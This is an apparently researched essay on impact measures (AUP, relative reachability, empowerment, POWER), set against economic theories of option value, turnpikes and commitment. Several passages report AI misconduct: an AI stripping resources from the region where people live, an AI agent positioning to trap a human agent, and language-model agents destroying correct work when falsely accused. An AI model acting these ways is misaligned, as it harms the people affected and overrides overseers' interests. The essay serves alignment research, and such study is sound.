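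Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. On the task with the most unpredictable patterns, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. On another task, it caused 63% of the side effects but earned less reward than the agent with no penalty. With a high enough λ, the AUP agent stopped moving.

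So the reply depends on finding a weight that blocks the harmful acts and permits the useful ones. Penalising gains makes this harder, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that it can deter an agent from desirable changes more than penalising losses alone. Turner said in an AXRP interview that impact measures will have a lot of trouble when an agent must make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on what people really want. Version B is such a case, since someone has to know whether the camp or the far side matters more. In another AXRP (2021) interview, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about human preferences. One way to supply it is to give some states more weight than others. If nobody cared about the camp, its three rooms could have a weight of zero, and relative reachability would let the agent cross without penalty.

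*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that are unsure what state they are in, by comparing the expected value of each auxiliary goal before and after an action. It still penalises gains as much as losses, but it ranks low impact above the task instead of trading one off against the other. The weights are meant to stop any task reward from making up for a breach of low impact. The designer can therefore no longer allow the omelette by lowering β, and has to choose auxiliary goals that broken eggs don't affect.

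*Learning to Undo* (2025) keeps the trade-off but penalises only irreversibility. It subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is an estimate of how reversible the action is. Crossing the bridge would incur the full penalty λ in both versions, whatever lay on the far side. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested this method alongside others meant to let robots learn safely or without someone resetting them. With all of them, agents got permanently trapped more often as the environment became less reversible.

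For AI agents that use software tools, a check before an action can replace a penalty. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied language-model agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A gate blocked deletions and other destructive steps until the agent cited verifiable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. This cut unnecessary corrections by about 72%, and the agent could still delete a file when there was good reason.

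## Spending a stockpile and knowing when to stop waiting

On the bridge map, an agent in camp has its load of fuel and an agent beyond the bridge has none. Location shows how much fuel is left, so nobody had to decide whether fuel counts. With most stockpiles, location doesn't show how much is left. A household that burns firewood over the winter lives in the same rooms in spring, but with a smaller woodpile.

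### Whether the fuel gauge counts

Suppose the agent has F units of fuel in the 3 camp rooms without the bridge. At each step it can stay where it is, move to another room, or burn one unit without moving. It can end up in any of the 3 rooms with 0 to F units left, so there are 3(F + 1) possible end states if the state includes the fuel level, and 3 if it includes only the room. With 9 units in the drum, burning one changes the scores as follows.

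| | State includes fuel | State leaves fuel out |
|---|---|---|
| Places to end up | from 30 to 27 | 3, unchanged |
| Long-horizon empowerment | from 4.91 to 4.75 bits | 1.58 bits, unchanged |
| POWER at γ = 1 | from 0.968 to 0.964 | 0.750, unchanged |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.1 | 0 |

Burning fuel counts as an irreversible loss if the state includes the fuel level, and as no loss if it doesn't. Sometimes only one of these descriptions is valid. If fuel could open a door, for example, what happens next would depend on the fuel level, so a state without it would violate the Markov property. But if fuel has no effect on where the agent can go, both descriptions are valid and the designer has to choose.

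One problem with including the fuel level is that the loss of empowerment then depends on how finely fuel is measured. Burning all 9 units reduces empowerment from log₂ 30 to log₂ 3, a loss of 3.32 bits. If the gauge reads in tenths of a unit, the same drum has 91 levels, and emptying it reduces empowerment by 6.51 bits. Another problem is that the measures weight the units differently. Burning the first unit reduces empowerment by 0.15 bits, while burning the last reduces it by 1 bit, because the number of reachable states falls from 6 to 3. Under relative reachability, the penalty is 0.1 for every unit.

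The share of goals gives a stranger result. With uniform rewards, each combination of room and fuel level has its own reward, so an agent might value having exactly 4 units in the drum for its own sake. Because only 3 of the 30 combinations have a full drum, burning some fuel is optimal for 90% of goals when γ is close to 1. Agents with these goals burn fuel to reach the level they prefer, whether or not the fire is useful to them.

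The maximum occupancy principle also leads an agent to spend its fuel, simply because burning it is a fourth thing to do, besides staying and moving to either of the other rooms. At γ = 0.9, an occupancy agent with one unit left burns it with a probability of 11% at each step, which gives it a 90% chance of burning it within 20 steps. An agent that picks its moves at random burns it more often (25%), because the occupancy agent favors keeping the fourth move available.

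None of these scores depends on what the fuel does when it burns, yet that is why people store fuel.

### Resources that matter because the agent spends them

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model in which resources are valuable only through their use. Its universe is divided into regions, each with its own state. At every time step the agent picks an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.

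Before acting, the agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions. The resources it allots to a region determine which actions it can take there, though it can always take a special action called HALT, which needs nothing. Each region then returns some resources, perhaps more than went in and perhaps fewer:

next resources = (resources held − resources allotted) ∪ resources returned.

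A resource is anything that makes actions possible, including technology as well as energy and matter. A strategy is a full sequence of actions and resource allotments, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources for each step when that step comes.

The agent chooses a feasible strategy that gives the highest utility, which is a sum over the final states of the regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

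This sum has no term for resources, so an agent that finishes with a full storehouse scores no higher than one that finishes with an empty one, provided the regions end up in the same states.

The theorems concern regions the agent doesn't care about, where Uᵢ is the same for every state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for such a region that may need resources to run, but returns them all at every step and at some point yields new ones. If the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any, every optimal strategy includes at least one action that takes new resources from the region. This is because a strategy that takes none does worse elsewhere and can't make up the difference in the region, which contributes the same utility whatever state the agent leaves it in. An agent that cares a little about the region behaves the same way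 if its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

The Bit Universe example shows an agent using up a stock. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. An X is disordered and can never change again. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

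Suppose the agent cares about a region that reads 000 but not about one that reads 101, and it starts with no energy. Using only the first region, it could burn one bit to flip another and finish with a single 1. If it burns all three bits of the second region, it can turn the first into 111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the neglected region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of that region's bits. A far-sighted empowerment maximiser in the same universe would burn nothing, since every burn is irreversible.

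Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI system that didn't care what happened in the region where people live would strip that region of resources whenever doing so brought a net gain, even if it could find far more energy elsewhere. They describe their model as simple, and the discussion in *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* leaves open how sensitive the result is to changes in the model.

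Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because they take energy to make and later return it. But their definition requires every step to return what went in, so solar panels qualify only if making them and collecting the energy count as a single step. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a gain that comes after a loss, such as the one beyond the corridor on the bridge map, although an optimal agent in the model would still pursue it if it were worthwhile. The model also allows strategies of any length and counts only the final state, so it doesn't determine how long the agent should gather resources before using them.

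### Running the stock down

Economists faced the question of timing when they asked how a society should build up its capital over a fixed period. In 1958, Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared the best plan to a trip by turnpike, a fast toll road. On a short trip the minor roads may be best, but on a long one it is better to take the turnpike, "even if this means adding a little mileage at either end" (quoted in Trélat and Zuazua, 2025, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*). The turnpike stands for the mix of capital goods that grows fastest. A planner who wants a different mix at the end should still keep the fast-growing mix for most of the period and switch near the end.

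Later versions replace the fastest growth with the best steady state. Trélat and Zuazua describe a nearly optimal plan with three steps: go quickly to the best steady state, stay there, and leave just in time to reach the required end point. For one standard class of problems, they prove that at time t in a plan of length T, the optimal path is no farther from the steady state than a constant times

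e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)),

where ν is a positive number that doesn't depend on T. The first term fades after the start and the second grows only near the end. Lengthening the plan therefore adds time on the turnpike and hardly changes the two ends.

Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a fishery. The stock of fish x grows at the rate x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate, between 0 and 5. The fishery earns 2xu − x − 2u per unit of time. The best plan brings the stock to 2.75, holds it there by fishing at a rate of 2.25, and switches to the maximum rate near the end. This last burst takes about 0.23 units of time however long the plan is, and reduces the stock to about 1.7. At first the burst earns nearly three times as much as steady fishing, but as the fish become scarcer its earnings fall, reaching the steady level at the final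 moment. Starting the burst earlier would therefore not raise total earnings.

During the plan, fish left in the water are valuable because they breed, but fish left over at the end earn nothing, so the planner runs the stock down. Faulwasser and Grüne show that this final departure from the steady state depends on how the end of the period is modeled. A manager who had to hand over a stock of exactly 2.75 would have no reason to leave the steady state.

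Other models show the same pattern. Cass (1966), in *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation*, proved a turnpike theorem for a society that maximises its welfare from consumption over a finite period. Such a society may have to leave a minimum amount of capital at the end, but HET Website's *Optimal Growth* explains that it should leave no more than that, because it would have given up the extra consumption for nothing. Artzrouni and Cassagnard (2010), in *The discrete Nerlove-Arrow model*, find that over a long enough period the optimal capital stays at a steady value, then decays as the end approaches.

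Without an end date, the fishery would stay at 2.75 forever while still yielding a continuous catch. A drum of fuel doesn't replenish itself, so an agent can keep it steady only by never burning any, and then it gets nothing from the fuel. An agent that scores its position over the next n steps also has no end date, because it looks n steps ahead again at every step. It therefore never reaches a time when leftover fuel is worthless.

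### What waiting is worth

The fishery manager knows everything in advance. When the future is uncertain, the agent has another reason to hold back, because it may learn something while it waits.

Suppose an investor can put 100 into a project but can't take it back out. The project will turn out to be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chance, and money next year counts as much as money today. Investing now is worth ½ × 180 + ½ × 60 − 100 = 20. If the investor waits a year to learn the project's value, they can invest only if it is 180. Waiting is worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 0 = 40, so they should wait.

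Now suppose that waiting also forfeits the 30 of income the project would have earned in its first year. Investing now is then worth 20 + 30 = 50, while waiting is still worth 40, so the investor should invest now, even though they will regret it half the time.

In both cases, the 40 comes entirely from the possibility of investing later. Someone who decided to wait forever would have the same opportunity every year, but it would be worth nothing. Holding an option therefore can't be an agent's whole aim, because an option gets its value from what happens when somebody uses it.

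Two papers on land use introduced this reasoning into environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that might permanently destroy a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

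Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. A planner decides now whether to develop a piece of land, and if they don't, they can decide again later. Let B₀ be the later benefit of leaving the land alone and B₁ the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. The quasi-option value of leaving it alone for now is

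E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]).

In the first term, the planner learns the benefits and then picks the better use. In the second, they pick the use with the higher average benefit. The difference can't be negative, because a planner who learns the benefits can still choose by the averages. In the project example, B₀ is 0 and B₁ is either 80 or −40, so the quasi-option value is 40 − 20 = 20. The investor should wait if waiting costs less than 20 in forgone income and act if it costs more.

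The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. Changing the project shows why each matters. If its two possible values were 130 and 110, the average would be the same, but the investor would go ahead whatever the news, so waiting would add nothing. If the investor could sell the project back for 100, investing now would also be worth 40, since they could undo it in the bad case. And if no news ever came, they would face the same gamble, worth 20, after waiting a year.

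In these examples the investor does all of the project or none of it. When they can choose how much to invest, the prospect of learning doesn't always make them more cautious. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning justifies extra caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

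### When to use the option

Economists apply the same reasoning to business investment. In *The new option view of investment*, Dixit and Pindyck compare a chance to invest with a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that builds a factory gives up its right to wait, and the value of that right is part of the factory's cost.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chance, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income from building now is worth $1,100 today, for a profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today. Building now gives up the option to wait, so its full cost is $800 + $386 = $1,186, which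 is more than the $1,100 the factory is worth. If construction cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

Pindyck also treats a firm that can wait as long as it likes while the value of the project, V, drifts up and down at random. The firm should invest when V reaches a critical value,

V* = I × β/(β − 1),

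where I is the cost of the project and β is a number above 1 that depends on the interest rate r, the volatility of the project's value σ, and the cost of delay δ:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

The cost of delay works like the dividend on a share, which goes to the share's owner and not to someone who only holds an option to buy it. With r and δ both at 4% a year and a volatility of 20%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Raising the volatility to 30% raises this threshold to about 2.8 times the cost, because there is more to learn by waiting. Doubling δ to 8% while keeping the volatility at 20% lowers the threshold to about 1.4 times the cost.

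As δ falls towards zero, β falls to 1 and the threshold rises without limit, so a firm that loses nothing by waiting should never invest. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) reached the corresponding conclusion that a firm should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

Fisher argues that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's value of being able to postpone are formally equivalent. In the project example, both are 20 when waiting forfeits no income. But when waiting forfeits 30, the quasi-option value is still 20, while the right to postpone adds nothing because the investor's best choice is to act now. Fisher's proof cancels the first-period benefits, which works only if acting and waiting bring the same benefit in that period. A positive quasi-option value is therefore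 not enough reason to keep waiting, since the income lost may exceed it.

POWER contains the first half of the quasi-option formula, since at γ = 1 it averages the best reachable reward. In version A of the bridge example, an agent in camp has a POWER of 11/12. If it had to settle in a room before learning its goal, it would get 1/2 on average, so learning first is worth 5/12 per step. Once it knows its goal, the quasi-option value is zero because it has nothing more to learn. But an agent that maximises POWER instead of reward never settles on a goal, so it never collects the rewards that an agent with a goal would lose by waiting.

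Long-horizon empowerment doesn't penalise delay either, which is why the empowerment maximiser in version A keeps the bridge open for ever. Path entropy does provide something like a dividend, because an agent that puts off crossing misses the extra entropy of the far rooms. But this dividend depends only on how many ways there are to move around on the far side, so it would be the same if the agent wanted something in the camp.

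### Empowerment with a goal

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, add the missing payoff to empowerment. Their version considers only those ways of choosing the next h actions that meet a minimum standard of performance:

max I(A; S) subject to E[Q(s, A)] ≥ Q̄.

Here Q(s, A) is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the action sequence A from state s and then pursues its goal optimally, and Q̄ is the standard. In practice, the method uses a weight µ on reward instead of setting Q̄ directly. The agent picks the move that leads to the best combination of expected reward and remaining empowerment. At µ = 0 the agent ignores the goal, and at a high enough µ it takes the optimal route.

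The tests used grids where the agent could stay or move in four directions. In most of them, a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and slipped sideways the rest of the time. The agent lost a point at every step until it reached its goal. On a nine-by-nine grid, with no weight on the goal, it averaged 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment and scored 1.78 points less than optimal play. As the weight on the goal, µ, rose, both numbers fell towards zero. Empowerment fell because an agent trying to reach one place quickly has few acceptable next actions.

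In another grid, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few places to go. At µ = 0.03, it stopped at the entrance and took neither the tunnel nor the longer route. At µ = 0.04, it stopped one square inside. At µ = 0.17, it went through to the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare the stopped agent to one that isn't sure its current goal is the real one and stays where it could still pursue another.

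But the agent loses a point for every step it stands there, and the loss never makes it move. Its choice depends only on where it is, so it faces the same comparison after a thousand steps as after one. The investor in the project example waits for a specific piece of news and then decides, while this agent has no date by which it will know more. A goal won't make it stop waiting if the weight on that goal is too low.

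Staying flexible should help when goals change, so they also tested that. On an 18-by-18 grid, an optimal agent headed for its goal through a tunnel, while a flexible agent (µ = 0.03) took a longer route through more open ground. After 5, 6, 7 or 8 steps, the goal jumped to a random square, and both agents headed there. Over 10,000 simulations, the flexible agent did no worse than the optimal agent after the change and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for taking a longer route to stay flexible, because the goal moved in every run and scoring started only when it moved. The comparison therefore leaves out the longer route's disadvantage when the goal stays put.

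In the last experiment, the agent could choose between two goals. The route to the first crossed squares that deducted 1.5 points instead of 1, and the route to the second crossed squares where the agent was much more likely to slip. At µ = 10.2, it went to the second goal despite the risk of slipping, as an optimal agent would. At µ = 6.7, it took the larger deduction and went to the first, where it kept more control over its movements. In both cases it walked up the middle of the grid, with both goals still open, and turned only when it had to choose.

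The agent loses very little by delaying its commitment, since it approaches both goals as it walks. It also learns nothing on the way, because it knew the map, the penalties and the chance of slipping from the start. So by the reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, keeping both goals open had no quasi-option value. Doing so would have had some if one of the goals might disappear, and the amount would have depended on the probability of that happening and how much the agent stood to lose. The weight µ includes neither the probability nor the loss. Someone who knows that an agent's goal has a one-in-ten chance of changing still has to choose between a µ of 0.03, which leaves the agent standing outside the tunnel, and 0.17, which sends it through.

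## Binding oneself: when fewer choices bring better outcomes

An agent that stops outside a tunnel in case its goal changes gives up reward to keep choices it may never use. Economists have a theory of when keeping options open is worthwhile, as well as theories about people who would pay to have fewer choices.

### Menus and future tastes

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a menu now and pick one item from it later. Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant today for next week. One restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third serves both. The diner is equally likely to want fish or steak next week. The dish they want will be worth 10 to them and the other 4. Each of the first two restaurants is therefore worth 7 on average, while the third is worth 10 because the diner can order whichever dish they want. A diner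 who already knew which dish they would want would value the third restaurant no more than the better of the other two.

Kreps made two main assumptions. A menu is at least as good as any part of it. And if adding certain dishes to a menu gains the diner nothing, adding them to a longer version of that menu gains nothing either. With a finite number of dishes, anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

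V(A) = Σ p(s) max u(x, s),

where A is the menu, s is a possible future taste, p(s) is its probability, and the maximum is over the items x in A.

POWER, the average of optimal value over many reward functions, has the same form. If the agent will end up settling in one of a set A of outcomes, its POWER at γ = 1 is

E[max R(x)],

again with the maximum over A. Each reward function R is one possible taste. The main difference is that Kreps infers the tastes from a person's choices between menus, while whoever computes POWER has to supply the reward functions.

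Removing an option from a menu can't raise the maximum value under any reward function, so it can't raise POWER, which averages those maximums. Part of a menu therefore never has higher POWER than the whole. This also holds when γ is below 1, where the options are policies, because blocking an action only removes policies. Blocking an action can't raise empowerment either, because the agent could already have chosen not to use it.

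These results depend on the agent choosing well from whatever options remain, and on nothing else changing when an option is removed. People who want fewer choices usually doubt one of these conditions.

### Restraining a later self

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of rational self-binding. Robert Strotz had already modelled the problem in 1955 as a change of preferences, in which an agent knows it will later want something it doesn't want now and removes the option in advance. In a field study called "Tying Odysseus to the Mast", Ashraf, Karlan and Yin studied a commitment savings product in the Philippines (listed in Dean's 2022 lecture notes, *Temptation and Self Control*).

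Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain self-binding without any change of preferences. A woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger but knows she will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go somewhere that serves both and resist. Resisting takes effort, so she values a menu A at

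U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y).

Here u is how much she values a dish when nothing tempts her, v is how tempting the dish is, and both maxima are over the dishes in A. She orders the dish that gives the first maximum. The second maximum is subtracted, so the most tempting dish in A lowers the score whether or not she orders it.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. The vegetarian restaurant is then worth 10 to her, and a hamburger bar is worth 4. At a restaurant that serves both, she orders the vegetarian dish, but the effort of resisting the hamburger lowers the restaurant's value to 10 − 3 = 7. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would order it, and the mixed restaurant would be worth (4 + 8) − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger bar.

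Gul and Pesendorfer replace Kreps's first assumption with another: combining two menus gives a menu no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. They acknowledge that this can fail, for example if temptations add up so that the combined menu is harder to resist than either of the two.

The two accounts also differ on whether self-binding makes the agent better off. In Strotz's model, removing the hamburger satisfies the morning self but frustrates the lunchtime self, so it isn't a clear gain. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the diner has the same preferences all day and is better off without the temptation.

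POWER can't measure this gain because it has no term like the second maximum, which grows with the menu and lowers its value. POWER also assumes that the agent keeps its goal and pursues it perfectly, which leaves no later self to restrain. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) derives an additive formula without Kreps's two main assumptions, so the formula can cover people who want commitment as well as people who want flexibility.

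Removing an option can raise path entropy when the agent moves at random, because such an agent can't avoid bad options. Suppose a camp of 3 rooms has a trapdoor to a cell with no exit. With the trapdoor open, the agent has 4 equally likely moves, and its path entropy over n steps is 8(1 − 0.75ⁿ) bits. With the trapdoor shut, it has 3 equally likely moves and gains 1.58 bits at every step. The open trapdoor scores higher over one or two steps, but the shut one scores higher from three steps on, because an agent that has fallen into the cell gains no more entropy.

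### Deterring a rival

An agent that trusts itself may still want fewer choices because of how others will respond. Schelling made this point, and economists have applied it to firms that want to keep competitors out of a market. Suppose a rival is deciding whether to enter a market that an incumbent has to itself. The rival would profit if the incumbent shared the market and lose money if the incumbent started a price war. Once the rival has entered, the incumbent would rather share than fight, so a threat to fight is not credible. But if the incumbent makes sharing impossible before the rival decides, the rival stays out.

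Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 how an incumbent could deter a rival from entering its market by building extra capacity before the rival decides. The cost of that capacity is then sunk, so the incumbent can fight an entrant more cheaply and may prefer fighting to sharing the market. In the theory of real options, which Dixit later wrote about with Pindyck, a firm has a reason to delay an investment it can't undo. Dixit's incumbent has a reason to invest early because the investment can't be undone, since it could back down if it could sell the plant.

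Suppose an incumbent firm can either wait or commit before a rival decides whether to enter its market. If it waits, the rival enters, and the incumbent can either fight, for a payoff of 0, or share the market, for a payoff of 4. If it commits by giving up the ability to share, the rival stays out, and the incumbent keeps the whole market, for a payoff of 10. Self-binding therefore raises the incumbent's payoff by 6, compared with waiting and then sharing.

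The measures don't use these payoffs. They see three permanent outcomes: fight, share and alone. After waiting, the incumbent can still choose between two of them, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, its POWER is 2/3. After committing it has only one possible outcome, which gives it 0 bits and a POWER of 1/2. The three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, and "alone" comes first in two of them, so committing is best for 1/3 of goals. (For the share of goals, γ is close to 1.)

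The result changes if an incumbent with the market to itself can use that position in more than one way. Suppose it can choose among four permanent uses, such as paying out the profits or building a laboratory, and the best of them still pays it 10.

| | Wait, rival enters | Commit, one use | Commit, four uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes left | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits |
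| POWER at γ = 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Share of goals for which committing is best | | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| This incumbent's payoff | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Waiting and committing would tie on all three measures with two uses, but committing wins with three or more. The incumbent gains 6 in every case, so the scores depend on whether the designer treats the market as an end in itself or as a resource that leads to other things. The fuel gauge raised a similar problem.

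This is consistent with the rule about menus. Committing removes one of the incumbent's actions, but it also changes what the rival does, so the outcomes after committing are not a subset of those after waiting. Before choosing, the incumbent could reach both sets. With four uses, it starts with six possible outcomes and a POWER of 6/7. Committing lowers this to 4/5 and waiting lowers it to 2/3, so even the POWER-seeking move leaves the incumbent with less POWER than it had before, as in version B of the bridge example.

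Reachability penalties discourage the commitment in both cases. With waiting as the baseline and the simplified penalties from the bridge example, relative reachability penalizes the loss of fighting and sharing. The penalty is 2/3 when the market has one use and 1/3 when it has four, because the two lost outcomes are then a smaller share of the total. AUP also penalizes the gain of new outcomes, so its penalty is 1, the maximum, in both cases.

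### A rival that knows the incumbent's goals

All of these scores treat the rival as part of the environment. Like the bridge, the rival follows a fixed rule. It enters unless the incumbent visibly can't share the market, even if the incumbent enjoys price wars.

Suppose a cleverer rival knows the incumbent's ranking of the three outcomes and enters only if the incumbent would share. For the three rankings that put fighting above sharing, the rival stays out whether or not the incumbent commits. For the other three, the rival enters unless the incumbent commits, so committing helps the incumbent that ranks "alone" first and harms the two that rank "share" first. Overall, committing is strictly better for 1/6 of rankings, strictly worse for 1/3, and neutral for half.

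Waiting also becomes less valuable on average, because an incumbent that would most like a price war can't have one. The rival sees this preference and stays away. With uniform rewards, the average value falls from 2/3 to 7/12. This is still above the 1/2 from committing, but it is no longer POWER in the original sense, because what happens after waiting now depends on the incumbent's reward function.

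Such a rival also makes Dixit's kind of commitment possible without removing any action. An incumbent that has sunk money into a plant can still share the market. The rival stays out because it expects the incumbent to prefer fighting, and empowerment ignores preferences.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a fixed rule for the other agent in a model of a robot that is meant to empower a person. They fold the robot's behaviour into the person's channel:

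p(s′|s, a) = Σ π(b|s) P(s′|s, a, b).

Here a is the person's action, b is the robot's action, and π(b|s) is the probability that the robot takes b in state s. The robot can respond to the state but not to the person's goal, which it doesn't know.

They also define goal revelation, which measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens, and prove that it can't exceed empowerment. In the market example, suppose an observer thinks the incumbent is equally likely to prefer fighting or sharing. If the rival has entered, the incumbent's choice reveals 1 bit. A committed incumbent that can use the market in only one way reveals nothing, because it would do the same whatever it wanted. The 1 bit comes too late to influence the first rival's entry, but it could matter to a second rival in another town.

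Revealing a goal is different from achieving it. If someone rewired a control panel so that every button produced the wrong result, an observer who knew the wiring could still work out what the person wanted, but the person would never get it. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment, revelation and the ability to attain goals were correlated, but their best states matched only about half the time.

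### When a commitment works

A commitment works only if the rival sees it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the rival's observation can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

To see why, suppose committing costs the incumbent 1 and the rival misreads the incumbent's choice 1% of the time. The rival gets 4 if the two share, loses 4 in a fight, and gets 0 if it stays out. In an equilibrium, each firm's strategy is the best reply to the other's. If the rival is certain the incumbent will commit, it treats any contrary sign as an error and stays out whatever it sees. But the incumbent could then save the cost of committing, so this isn't an equilibrium. If the rival is certain the incumbent won't commit, it dismisses any sign of commitment and enters. Committing would then only get the incumbent into a fight, so it doesn't commit and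 gets 4.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out strategies that involve chance. If the firms can randomise, the game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the example, the incumbent commits 99% of the time. The rival stays out when it sees a commitment and enters 17% of the time when it doesn't. That is just enough risk to stop the incumbent from saving the cost every time. The incumbent averages 8.98, compared with 9 if the rival could see perfectly.

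*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion for games with more players. At least one of the outcomes possible with perfect observation remains possible when observation is slightly noisy, except in games whose payoffs contain special coincidences, such as certain ties. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment that varied the quality of the second player's signal across four versions of a game like Bagwell's and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. So imperfect observation weakens a commitment less than the original result suggests, though the 4 remains a possible outcome in the example.

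The rival also has to believe that the incumbent can't go back. If the incumbent could restore its ability to share, it would do so as soon as the rival entered, because sharing gives it 4 and fighting gives it 0. The rival would anticipate this and enter. A reversible commitment therefore wouldn't deter the rival, and an agent that never makes irreversible moves can't deter anyone in this way. Similarly, the partners of Bostrom's promise-keeping software agent have to trust that it won't later change itself back.

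### POWER with several agents

midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended POWER to games with several players. (The names belong to Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner.) Each player has a reward function drawn at random. A player's POWER is the reward it could get from its best action, averaged over its possible reward functions, while the other players' strategies stay fixed.

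Stavrianos and Turner prove that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match and the other wins 1 if they don't, so c = 1. If both always show heads, the first player wins every round, but the second could win every round by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. If both choose at random, neither can average more than 1/2, and the total is 1. They conclude that POWER becomes scarcer as players get better at exploiting each other's mistakes.

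This definition leaves out the benefit of commitment. Players choose "independently, not sequentially", so nobody can see a commitment and respond to it. If the rival's strategy is fixed at "enter", giving up the ability to share lowers the incumbent's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend the definition to games played over several steps, where a commitment could have an effect.

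*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo [Simon Suo], 2022) takes a different approach, using two agents to represent a human and an AI. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze these policies and train the AI against them, again for many reward functions. Each agent's POWER is the average value it obtains once both are acting. The AI learns second because Harris and Suo expect a powerful AI to learn much faster than people do.

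In one experiment, a human agent and an AI agent shared a maze of 31 squares. Their reward functions were independent, but each depended on both agents' positions, so one agent's move changed the rewards available to the other. The human agent had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI was in a dead end. Across all 961 combinations of positions, the agents' POWER was negatively correlated, even though their goals were unrelated.

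Harris and Suo then stopped the agents from occupying the same square. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they were next to each other, which made their interests less opposed. The rule made the interests of far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI had the most POWER when the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to block the exit. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the experimenters raised the discount factor.

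A reader of an earlier post in Harris's series objected that POWER does not account for self-binding. Suppose a used-car seller and a buyer would both accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. The buyer publicly and verifiably commits never to pay more than $5,000. The seller's best response is to sell at $5,000, so the buyer has gained by giving up options. Harris replied that this was one of many strategies that sacrifice an agent's own options to constrain someone else's, and pointed to the corridor as an example. To trap the human agent, the AI has to stand at the exit, which limits its own movements. The AI had more POWER when it was able to do this than when it was doing it. Harris concluded that keeping the option to commit is useful, while the value of actually committing depends on the context.

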